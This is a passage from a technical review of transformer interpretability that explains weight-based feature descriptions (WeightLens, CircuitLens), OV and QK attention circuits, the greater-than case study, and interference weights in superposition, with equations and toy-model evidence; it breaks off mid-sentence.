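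Three prompts all suggested that feature 479 responds to phrases like "with an estimated annual revenue". Such phrases appeared among its strongest activations, but many weaker activations were on quite different text. Most contributions in this study came from earlier tokens through attention heads, and the researchers found these connections harder to interpret than direct ones.

### WeightLens: automatic descriptions from weights

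Each blind study took a lot of manual work. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated the weight-based part with a method called WeightLens. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

WeightLens assumes that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. It measures this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average. The method starts at the first layer and works upwards, with three steps for each feature:

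1. It computes the feature's de-embedding and logit weights, and keeps the tokens with a z-score above 4 in GPT-2 small, or above 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers and keeps those with a z-score above 3. The tokens that describe these earlier features become further candidates for the new feature's description.
3. It runs the model on each candidate input token without any context, and discards the tokens that do not activate the feature.

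The description consists of the surviving tokens, reduced to their dictionary forms. Tokens from the logit weights are an optional addition because the method cannot check them. The third step uses activations, so WeightLens is not purely weight-based, but it needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write the descriptions.

The second step is necessary because a de-embedding can be misleading. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "all", but the top entries in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. One of its strongest fixed connections comes from a layer 18 feature whose de-embedding has "All", "all" and "ALL" near the top. In an attribution graph for "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributes 60.7 to the layer 18 feature, far more than anything else does. It contributes only 8.9 to the layer 20 feature,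 which also receives 8.0 from the layer 18 feature. Direct links between input and output tokens can mislead in the same way. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest link from "IN" is to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. To judge the quality of the descriptions, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used four measures that rely on a language model:

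- Clarity is high if texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on existing texts that fit the description than on others.
- Purity is high if the feature is active only on texts that fit.
- Faithfulness is high if strengthening or weakening the feature changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

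WeightLens was compared with two sets of descriptions that language models had written from activating texts. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and the other from MaxAct\*, which shows the language model 15 of a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. The averages below cover the ten tested layers of Gemma-2-2B, with about 250 features per layer.

| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct\* |
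|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens did better on clarity and worse on purity. Its tokens do activate the feature, but the feature is often active on other text too. These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance because a feature with no surviving tokens has no WeightLens description to score. Faithfulness was very low for all three methods. The researchers suspect that changing a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect because other features do similar work.

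### Features that depend on context

The third step of WeightLens works only for features that respond to a token regardless of its context. For these features, the token's embedding supplies enough input to activate them, either directly or through other features at the same position. A context-dependent feature also needs input from other tokens, which arrives through attention heads and changes with the prompt. Its fixed weights may correctly show one of the inputs it needs, but not which combination is enough to activate it.

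A layer 3 feature in Gemma-2-2B is active in Python code that draws plots. It has a strong fixed connection from a layer 2 feature for "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense. But neither word activates the layer 3 feature by itself, so WeightLens discards both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature and often appears in its strongest examples. The resulting description is correct but leaves out the plotting code. But the features that WeightLens can't describe are also hard for other methods, since the Neuronpedia descriptions of those features scored poorly too.

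Golimblevskaia and colleagues designed a second method, CircuitLens, for such features. It runs the model on a dataset and samples 100 texts per feature, including some that activate it weakly. For each text, it calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the feature through each attention head, and hides the tokens that contributed little. It can also let the model continue the text and mark the new tokens that the feature helped to produce. It then groups texts with similar contributing features and heads, and a language model describes each group and merges the descriptions.

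This can uncover patterns that activations alone do not show. One layer 12 feature fires on many different nouns. Hiding the irrelevant tokens with CircuitLens showed that these nouns refer to something already mentioned, or follow words such as "the", "this" or "former". A layer 21 feature fires on "on" and on certain verbs, and mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

CircuitLens needs data, so it lacks the independence from data that makes fixed weights attractive. With a dataset of 24 million tokens, its descriptions had an average clarity of 0.43 over the same ten layers, equal to that of MaxAct\*, which used about a hundred times as much text. (MaxAct\* scored 0.50 in the WeightLens comparison, which evidently covered a different set of features.) Adding the WeightLens tokens raised the CircuitLens average to 0.51. With the larger dataset and only the strongest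 activations, CircuitLens reached 0.62 without the WeightLens tokens. The weights therefore partly substitute for data. Purity on the small dataset was 0.45, or 0.49 with the WeightLens tokens, compared with 0.62 for MaxAct\*.

### Why the middle layers are hardest to read

A direct link between a feature and a token is more useful when fewer layers lie between them. A first-layer MLP reads the embedding plus the output of a single attention layer, so the de-embedding covers much of what its features receive. Features in later layers also receive the output of every layer in between. Logit weights, by contrast, are more useful for features in later layers. The output of a last-layer feature goes straight to the unembedding, while later layers can amplify, cancel or transform the output of a middle-layer feature.

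WeightLens results fit this explanation in two of the three models. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the share of features with a description is highest in the early layers, drops in the middle and partly recovers towards the end. Gemma's layer 12 is the least readable, and even CircuitLens reached a clarity of only 0.27 there. In layer 21, many features link a word to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". GPT-2 small shows no drop in the middle. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from RoPE, a way of encoding token positions within attention that Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 does not. They did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

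The most detailed evidence on depth concerns sparse autoencoders. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the features whose top ten tokens form a coherent group. A feature passed if these tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers passed based on their de-embeddings, but almost none did after the first third of the model. With logit weights, the share of features that passed rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The percentages depend heavily on how strict the criteria are, but the pattern across layers changed little when Liu and Deng varied the criteria.

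In Gemma-2, each list was coherent for many features in the early and late layers and for fewer in the middle. Early features have coherent logit weights because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the encoder and decoder vectors of its autoencoder features point in similar directions. The two lists are therefore nearly the same, and a feature that detects a word also appears to promote it.

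*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that this appearance can be false. The tokens with the highest logit weights for a layer 8 feature in Gemma-2 are all forms of "primary". These tokens also activate the feature, but amplifying it hardly raised their probability. With a very strong boost, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 feature whose top tokens are forms of "hair" did make the model write about hair. In a sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly matched their input tokens, those in the last third mostly promoted their output tokens, and those in between did little of either. This confusion should be less common with transcoders, because they learn to turn one vector into another, so a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are less likely to align.

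Liu and Deng also measured how much the logit weights matter when the model runs. They removed single features with coherent logit weights from Gemma-2-9B, each on the prompt that activated it most, and recorded the change in the score of the feature's top token. The median change was 1.4 in layer 5, 0.8 in layer 20 and 7.1 in layer 40. Removing other features of similar size from the same layers changed the scores of the same tokens by less than 0.05. Features with coherent logit weights therefore affect their top tokens even in the middle of the model, though much less than near the end.

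Many of the remaining features may have no token-level meaning. Liu and Deng found features at every depth whose decoder vectors align closely with directions that particular attention heads in the next layer respond to. Removing one of these features changed the attention pattern many times more than removing a comparison feature did. In Gemma-2, the overall alignment between features and attention heads is strongest in the middle layers, where the fewest features have coherent links to tokens.

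## What happens to fixed weights when attention moves information?

Virtual weights connect features at the same token. If the source feature is active at an earlier token than the target, only attention heads can carry its output to the target, and how much they carry depends on the prompt.

### OV weights and QK weights

Elhage and colleagues divided the work of an attention head into two parts. The QK circuit, named after the "query" and "key" vectors it compares, determines how strongly the head attends from one token to each earlier one. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head writes at the later token when it attends to an earlier one.

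The OV circuit is a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, so it gives a fixed weight between two features. Dunefsky and colleagues extended their derivation to attention on this basis. Take a source feature *s* at token *p*, a target feature *t* at a later token *q*, and a head *h* in a layer between them. Leaving out normalisation, the source's contribution to the target's input through that head is

$$A^{h}_{s\to t} = a_s\,\alpha^{h}_{qp}\,O^{h}_{st}, \qquad O^{h}_{st} = \mathbf{e}_t\cdot W^{h}_{OV}\,\mathbf{d}_s,$$

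where $\alpha^{h}_{qp}$ is the fraction of the head's attention that goes from token *q* to token *p*. The OV weight $O^{h}_{st}$ is a virtual weight with the head's matrix inserted between the decoder and the encoder.

If the source feature has an activation of 3 and the OV weight is 2, the contribution is 6 when the head attends only to the source's token, and 0.6 when that token gets 10% of the attention. Attention is never negative, so a head's contribution has the same sign as its OV weight on every prompt. But two heads can have OV weights of opposite signs for the same pair of features, so the sign of their total can vary between prompts.

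The QK circuit also has a fixed matrix. The head uses it to compute a score for each pair of tokens from their residual streams, and a softmax function turns the scores into fractions that add up to one. Apart from a constant scaling factor,

$$\alpha_{qp} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_p)}{\sum_{r\le q}\exp(\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_r)}.$$

Because the denominator sums over all the tokens, each token's share of the attention depends on the other tokens' scores. If the source's token has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, the source's token gets 88% of the attention and the source contributes 5.3. Adding a third token with a score of 4 reduces the share to 12% and the contribution to 0.7, although the source, the target and the OV weight have not changed.

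Attribution graphs avoid this complication by holding attention fixed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that this makes OV circuits and transcoders together exactly linear for a given input. Such a graph shows what a head copied from a token, but not why the head attended to that token.

### The number of paths

A pair of features has one virtual weight but many OV weights. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, so there are 96 OV weights between a feature in layer 0 and one in layer 8, one for each head in layers 1 to 8. Information can also pass through several heads in turn. At each of the eight layers, it can go through one of 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes 13⁸, or about 816 million, possible routes. Each route has a fixed weight, the product of the matrices along it, but its contribution also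 depends on the attention of every head it passes through.

An edge in an attribution graph adds up all these routes. Ameisen and colleagues considered computing a separate global weight for every head, but argued that this would not be enough, because the weights would be useful only to someone who understood how each head's attention arises and would leave out chains of heads.

Single heads may also be the wrong units. Preliminary experiments in *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) suggest that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads, much as they spread features over neurons. The researchers trained a transcoder variant to imitate an attention layer, with each feature moving between tokens through a learned mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the variant needed two to four times as many active features for the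 same accuracy. They also found signs that some behaviours span layers. If behaviours are spread out in these ways, no single OV weight represents the connection between two concepts, and a table that lists heads separately splits that connection across several entries.

### The greater-than circuit

OV weights can be informative when a researcher already knows which head matters. The best example is how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this behaviour in 2023, found that the layer 10 MLP plays an important part, and analysed that MLP neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same behaviour with transcoders.

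The researchers began with one prompt and traced the paths that contributed most. These paths ran through features in layer 10, which received their input from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9. The researchers then generated all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. On these prompts, the strongest contributions through head 1 came from first-layer features with two-digit numbers at the top of their de-embeddings.

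When the researchers ranked first-layer features by their fixed OV weights through head 1 to the layer 10 features, without using any activations, the top features again had two-digit numbers among their strongest tokens. This surprised them, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

The features' effects on the output were also interpretable. For the three features with the most variable activations, the researchers plotted how strongly each starting year activates the feature and how much the feature raises the score of each possible final year. Each feature activates most strongly for a certain range of years, and it raises the scores of years after that range and lowers the scores of years before it. A few overlapping features of this kind can approximate "greater than" without explicitly comparing numbers.

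To compare transcoder features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the 100 most variable of each in layer 10. They kept only the top *k*, set the rest to zero and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to incorrect ones. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while matching that level took many more neurons. When fewer than 24 of each were kept, the features did better than the neurons.

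Performance dropped sharply when Dunefsky and colleagues added the 24th feature. They suggest this might be because the feature raises the scores of all the years about equally. That explanation seems incomplete, since an equal boost does not by itself change the years' relative probabilities. They also plotted the transcoder's performance without the feature. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

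The case study shows that fixed weights through a head can identify the right inputs among tens of thousands of features. But the researchers found the head and the layer 10 features using prompts that all had the same wording. The OV weights also don't explain why head 1 attends to the starting year.

### When the attention pattern is the main step

In other cases, most of the computation is choosing which token to attend to. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it. The attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier token to the output "Sally", but it does not show why the model copied that word rather than another. Earlier analyses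 of small attention-only models had explained this step, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be considered a regression here.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. Given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features for the letter B and for tokens that follow "(b)". It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affects the answer by directing attention to option B. The researchers manually found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role.

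A table of OV weights has the same limitation. It may correctly show that a head copies the letter of whichever option it attends to, but it doesn't show whether that option is A, B or C on a given prompt.

### Can we read a one-layer model as a list of rules?

Elhage and colleagues had hoped to read both circuits from the weights, at least in very small models. They described a one-layer model without MLPs as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram also uses one earlier token. For example, if "A" appeared earlier and the current token is "B", "C" becomes more likely. The QK matrix shows how strongly B attends to A, and the OV matrix shows how attending to A changes the score of C. A researcher can look up both without running the model.

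Critics objected that softmax makes the rules interact, so the model can do things that no list of independent rules can. Their counterexample uses four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. No single earlier letter helps predict it, since A, B, C and D each occur once with T and once with F.

Adding up separate rules for each letter doesn't work either. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the amounts by which the four letters raise the score of T relative to F. The two strings that end in T have totals of *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two that end in F have *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair of totals adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the first two cannot both be positive while the last two are both negative.

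A single attention layer with two heads solves the task. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely from Q to B and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C or D, and promotes T for C and F for D. The second head attends almost entirely to A and writes nothing if A is present. Otherwise, it promotes F for C and T for D. The first head's weights from C to T are the same in every string, but B's presence stops C from promoting T through that head.

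Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, replied that he thinks of this as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to binding among proteins, which have fixed tendencies to bind to one another. A protein that binds more strongly can block another, but the blocked protein still has a binding affinity. He added that he had known about the competition but had not realised it could produce this behaviour.

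The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about what counts as understanding a weight. The critics think we understand a weight only if we can say what it does without studying the other weights or the data. They imagine a head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles but is switched off in Python code, where it attends to keywords and writes nothing. A table of this head's tendencies would contain many noun rules that never operate in code. Olah prefers a table of all the tendencies, even if some rarely matter, because a description fitted to typical text may fail on unusual inputs. The table is complete for a one-layer model, but we cannot predict anything from its entries until we know which other tokens are present.

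In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and tested how well such rules predict when each output feature is active. Each rule pairs a feature at an earlier token with a feature at the current one. The QK weight between the two must be positive, and so must the OV weight from the earlier feature to the output feature. For example, one first-layer feature is active on "then" if "If" came before.

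About 100 such rules described more than half of the features well. The approximation was worse in higher layers, where features also needed more rules. The test was fairly easy, because it compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with texts on which the feature was inactive, and left out weak activations. Choosing rules by their weights alone gave higher precision but missed more activations than choosing them using a small amount of data.

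Competition was common in practice. Friedman and colleagues looked for distractors, which are features that attract more attention than the one in the rule and suppress the output feature. For example, one output feature is active at the end of web addresses, but the token "twitter" draws attention away and weakens it. The paper reports in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor, and in another that over a third do. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active on them. Adding up to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text lowered the activation further with each copy. The researchers also found a few features that depend on counts, including one that is more active when "games" appears several times. The weights can show what suppresses a feature, which is seldom apparent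 from texts that activate it strongly.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

The score between two tokens depends on both of their residual streams. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_p = \sum_{i,j} a_i(q)\,a_j(p)\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here *i* is a feature at the later token and *j* is one at the earlier token. The bracket is a fixed QK weight, which raises or lowers attention when both features are active. Every head has one of these weights for each pair of features, so there are very many. RoPE, the position encoding in Gemma and Llama, makes the QK map depend on the distance between the tokens, so a pair of features has a different weight at each distance.

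In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this formula to fill the gaps in attribution graphs. They list the largest terms for a head on a given prompt, and calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. The second calculation is impractical with transcoders, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes connections through MLP layers nonlinear, and loses the fixed weights that transcoders provide.

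The method gave a two-step explanation of the "Aunt Sally" case. At the word "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and so copy information about the title to the name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles, and so attend to "Sally". To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the attention calculation of about 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

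In the multiple-choice case, the heads that carry the letter B attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the role of these features by suppressing them at option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

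Another example shows why knowing the source and target features is not enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the decisive features receive strong input from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and its OV circuits turn the noun features into a signal for plausible properties. Another group attends to "banana" when the colour doesn't fit and produces a signal for a discordant statement. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' attention calculation was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

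The list of pairs explains a single attention score, but the attention also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### Progress in 2026

Some newer replacement models include attention while keeping transcoders for the MLPs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers that is meant to separate behaviours spread over several heads. A team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders and calls the results complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built with this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, and lists the pairs of features that contribute most to each attention unit's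 pattern.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku over a broad range of text and found that explanations of single examples can miss the general rule. One head helps process years, which the model's tokenizer splits into "1" and the remaining three digits. On individual examples, the pairs of features suggested that the head links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The same head also links the parts of long words and attends from one line break to another.

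To study the attention head that selects multiple-choice answers, researchers compared features after applying the head's fixed key matrix. The features closest to the "correct answer" feature were others that mark content as relevant, although these are almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream. This suggested that the head more generally finds content the model is about to repeat, and the examples they checked were consistent with that.

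A third head attends from one place to another that does not belong with it. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. This happens because the QK matrices map a country and its own cities to opposing directions, even though the two are similar in the residual stream. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, partly because an earlier head can place features for a country on an unrelated word.

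Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for the competition between tokens with a method called ACC++. It splits each earlier component's output into the directions that a head's QK matrix responds to. It then removes the most important pieces one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 81 connections, compared with 594 under an earlier version of the method. On a different task, an automated test found an interpretable pattern in 63% of the connections in GPT-2 small and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

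That task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The circuits fell into distinct groups depending on how the sentence was built. The signals the heads received depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

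## Why do features that never act together have large weights?

A virtual weight can be misleading even when both features are at the same token and attention plays no part. Two features may have a large virtual weight but never be active together, so the weight has no effect. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because features share a low-dimensional space. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues report that avoiding such weights was Anthropic's main motivation for studying attribution graphs. A graph contains only features that are active on its prompt, so it leaves out weights between features that are never active together.

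### Weight superposition

When a model packs many features into few dimensions, the weights between those features have to overlap too. Chris Olah named this effect "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023).

Features that never act together can have large weights between them because a feature's weights far outnumber the adjustable numbers that determine them. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and each layer's transcoder has 500,000 features. A target feature's encoder vector then has 1,000 entries, which determine its weights from all 500,000 features of an earlier layer. Once training has set 1,000 of those weights, the rest generally follow. The ideal circuit might connect the target to only 20 earlier features, but 1,000 adjustable numbers can't keep the other 499,980 weights at zero.

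Olah's note also describes how one real connection spreads to other pairs of features when a weight matrix lies between two layers. Let $W^*_{ij}$ be the ideal weight from feature *i* in the first layer to feature *j* in the second, and let $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ be their directions, each of length one. The actual matrix *W* is the sum of all the ideal weights, each placed along its own pair of directions. The weight that a researcher then measures from feature *a* to feature *b* is

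$$\mathbf{v}_b^\top W\,\mathbf{u}_a = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_a)(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_b).$$

The term with *i* = *a* and *j* = *b* is the ideal weight, and the other terms are interference. Suppose a Paris feature has an ideal weight of 2 to a France feature. Paris has an overlap (an inner product) of 0.2 with a violin feature in the first layer, and France has an overlap of 0.3 with a gravel feature in the second. The connection from Paris to France then adds 0.4 to the weight from violin to France, 0.6 to the weight from Paris to gravel, and 0.12 to the weight from violin to gravel.

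Olah noted that weights, unlike features, seem able to interfere constructively. For instance, if a Paris feature overlaps with a Lyon feature, the Paris feature's connection to France also gives the Lyon feature a useful weight to France.

### How large can accidental weights get?

Random vectors show how large a weight can become by chance, although trained features are not random. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of angles between random unit vectors. In *p* dimensions, their inner products are approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{p}$. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical inner product therefore has a magnitude of about 0.03.

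Ten million random vectors, one for each feature in the largest CLT for 18L, form 5 × 10¹³ pairs. With so many pairs, the largest inner products are much larger than the typical one. To leading order, the largest inner product among *n* vectors in *p* dimensions is $\sqrt{4\ln n/p}$. This gives 0.25, which smaller terms reduce to about 0.24. One pair in a million, or about 50 million pairs in total, has an inner product above 0.15. A researcher who sorts weights by size may have to look through all of these pairs to find real connections of similar strength.

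Because few features are active at once, the total input a target receives through these accidental weights is usually small. With 88 active features, an activation of 1 for each and random inner products, this total has a standard deviation of about 0.3. A target that needs an input of 2 to fire would almost never fire from accidental input alone.

The threshold also explains how two features can have a large positive weight between them and still never be active together. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.24 contributes 0.96, which is too little to activate this target without other input. Removing the weight would not change the loss, so training does not remove it.

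### How training shapes the overlaps

Training cannot make every overlap small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a lower bound for vectors of length one that greatly outnumber the *m* dimensions they share. The root-mean-square inner product between them is at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the same as for random vectors. This bound applies to a single set of vectors, but a virtual weight involves two sets, the decoder vectors and the encoder vectors. For virtual weights, the limit comes from the rank of the matrix that contains them, which cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

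Training can, however, influence which pairs overlap most. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is present and the network must detect that the other is absent, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and the network must determine how strong each one is. If two independent features each occur on 1% of inputs, exactly one is present on about 2% of inputs, where alternating interference can arise, and both are present on only 0.01%, where simultaneous interference can. In toy models, training seems to prevent large overlaps between features that often occur together but allow them between features that seldom do.

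Shi and colleagues illustrate the reason with three features in two dimensions, set 120° apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the readout is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which recovers the input exactly. If all three features have a value of 1, their vectors cancel and the result is the same as for an empty input. The arrangement therefore causes no errors for features that never occur together.

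Olah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy model with two sets of 100 features. On each input, two random features from one set were active, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Bricken and colleagues suggested that real models do something similar with different languages, which rarely appear in the same text. One neuron in their one-layer transformer responded to a mixture of several non-English languages.

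Features that never act together can have large weights between them by chance, or because training allows their directions to overlap. It is hard to predict how much each cause contributes in a real model. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the geometry depends on the training objective and on how features occur in the data. Correlated features can even have positively aligned directions that help the network reconstruct both.

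### Evidence from 18L

Ameisen and colleagues plotted the largest positive and negative virtual weights of a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games. Many of the most strongly connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games, but a few made sense, including another feature for saying the name of a game and one for Ultimate frisbee. When the researchers took co-activation into account, many more related features appeared at the top. They therefore argue that interference hides useful connections, though the original results could also suggest that the CLT's features or the weights between them are meaningless.

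They then tested whether other features show the same pattern. They sampled 1,000 features, spread equally across the layers, from those that were active on addition prompts and appeared in pruned attribution graphs. For every connection into or out of these features, they calculated the virtual weight and counted how often the two connected features were active on the same token in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data. They called a weight unused if the count was zero.

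Most weights were small, and the smallest were very often unused, meaning that the features they connect were never active together. In many size ranges, fewer than 10% of the weights were used. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the extremely large positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused.

Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but is not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens where a connection matters. With 88 of ten million features active per token, an average feature is active about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. If a connection matters only once in every 10,000 times its source feature is active, the sample probably contains no token where it matters.

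Two unrelated features of average frequency would be expected to act together only about 0.01 times in the sample. It is therefore normal for unrelated features never to act together, but the large weights between them need explaining. Interference is one explanation, but flaws in the CLT might be another, since its features may not match those the model uses. The share of unused weights also doesn't estimate the share of interference weights, because a weight between two features that do act together can still be irrelevant or harmful.

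### Why negative weights need separate treatment

The survey's reasoning works only for positive weights. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of −3 to a target lowers the target's input by 12. This may keep the target inactive whenever the source is active, in which case the connection itself prevents the two from being active together. Large negative weights were much rarer among pairs that were ever active together than among all pairs. Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, because strong inhibition would produce it even without interference.

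But interference would also produce these weights, since features that never occur together can point in opposite directions with little harm to the model's performance. Suppose a feature for Korean text has a large negative weight to one for Arabic text. The weight may stop the Arabic feature from firing by mistake on Korean text, or it may be a harmless result of the directions training gave the two features. Co-activation counts can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to remove the connection and check whether the Arabic feature becomes active on Korean text.

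### A toy model with known answers

Nobody knows which weights are real in 18L, so Olah and colleagues studied toy models, where the task determines which connections should exist. They published the work as an informal note in July 2025 and asked readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

They began with the model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a vector of features **x** into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it:

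$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The 2025 note treats this model as a circuit that should pass every feature on unchanged. The matrix $U = W^\top W$ contains the virtual weights from each input feature to each output feature. The diagonal entries, which connect each feature to itself, are the real weights. The other entries are interference, because the task requires no connections between different features.

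The first version had 100 features in 20 dimensions, which gave it 100 real weights and 9,900 interference weights. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs. If all the feature directions had length one, the root-mean-square interference weight would be at least about 0.2, by the lower bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues, compared with 1 for a real weight.

Olah and colleagues measured how much removing each weight changed the loss. A histogram coloured by this measure resembled the plots of logit weights that Bricken and colleagues made in 2023 for features in a one-layer transformer, such as those for Hebrew and Arabic script. In the Arabic plot, most logit weights cluster around zero, and a much smaller group far to the right consists mainly of weights to Arabic characters and fragments of them.

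### Comparing models trained from different seeds

Interference weights depend on where a training run places the features, while real weights depend on the task, so two training runs should agree only on the real weights. Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model with a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sampled data. When they plotted the two models' weights against each other, the real weights were clearly positive in both, and the interference weights in one model were independent of those in the other.

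Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in language models. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds and found a feature for Arabic script in each. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91 over about 40 million tokens. Both features' logit weights made Arabic tokens more likely, but the large central group of weights was relatively uncorrelated between the two. The researchers suggested that these central weights were interference and would ideally be zero.

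However, agreement between seeds does not reliably distinguish real weights from interference weights. Olah and colleagues had stopped training early because this matched the language model better. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still differed, but the interference became more structured. In one fully trained model, features formed pentagons, so the angles between them were 72° or 144°. In some other set-ups, two runs always arrived at the same arrangement of features, so the interference weights agreed as well as the real ones did.

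### When real and interference weights overlap in size

Ignoring small weights would remove much of the interference in the first toy model, but this doesn't work for every feature in a language model. For example, Bricken and colleagues also found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and its real and interference weights appear to overlap in size.

Olah and colleagues built a second toy model to reproduce this overlap. Its task is to calculate

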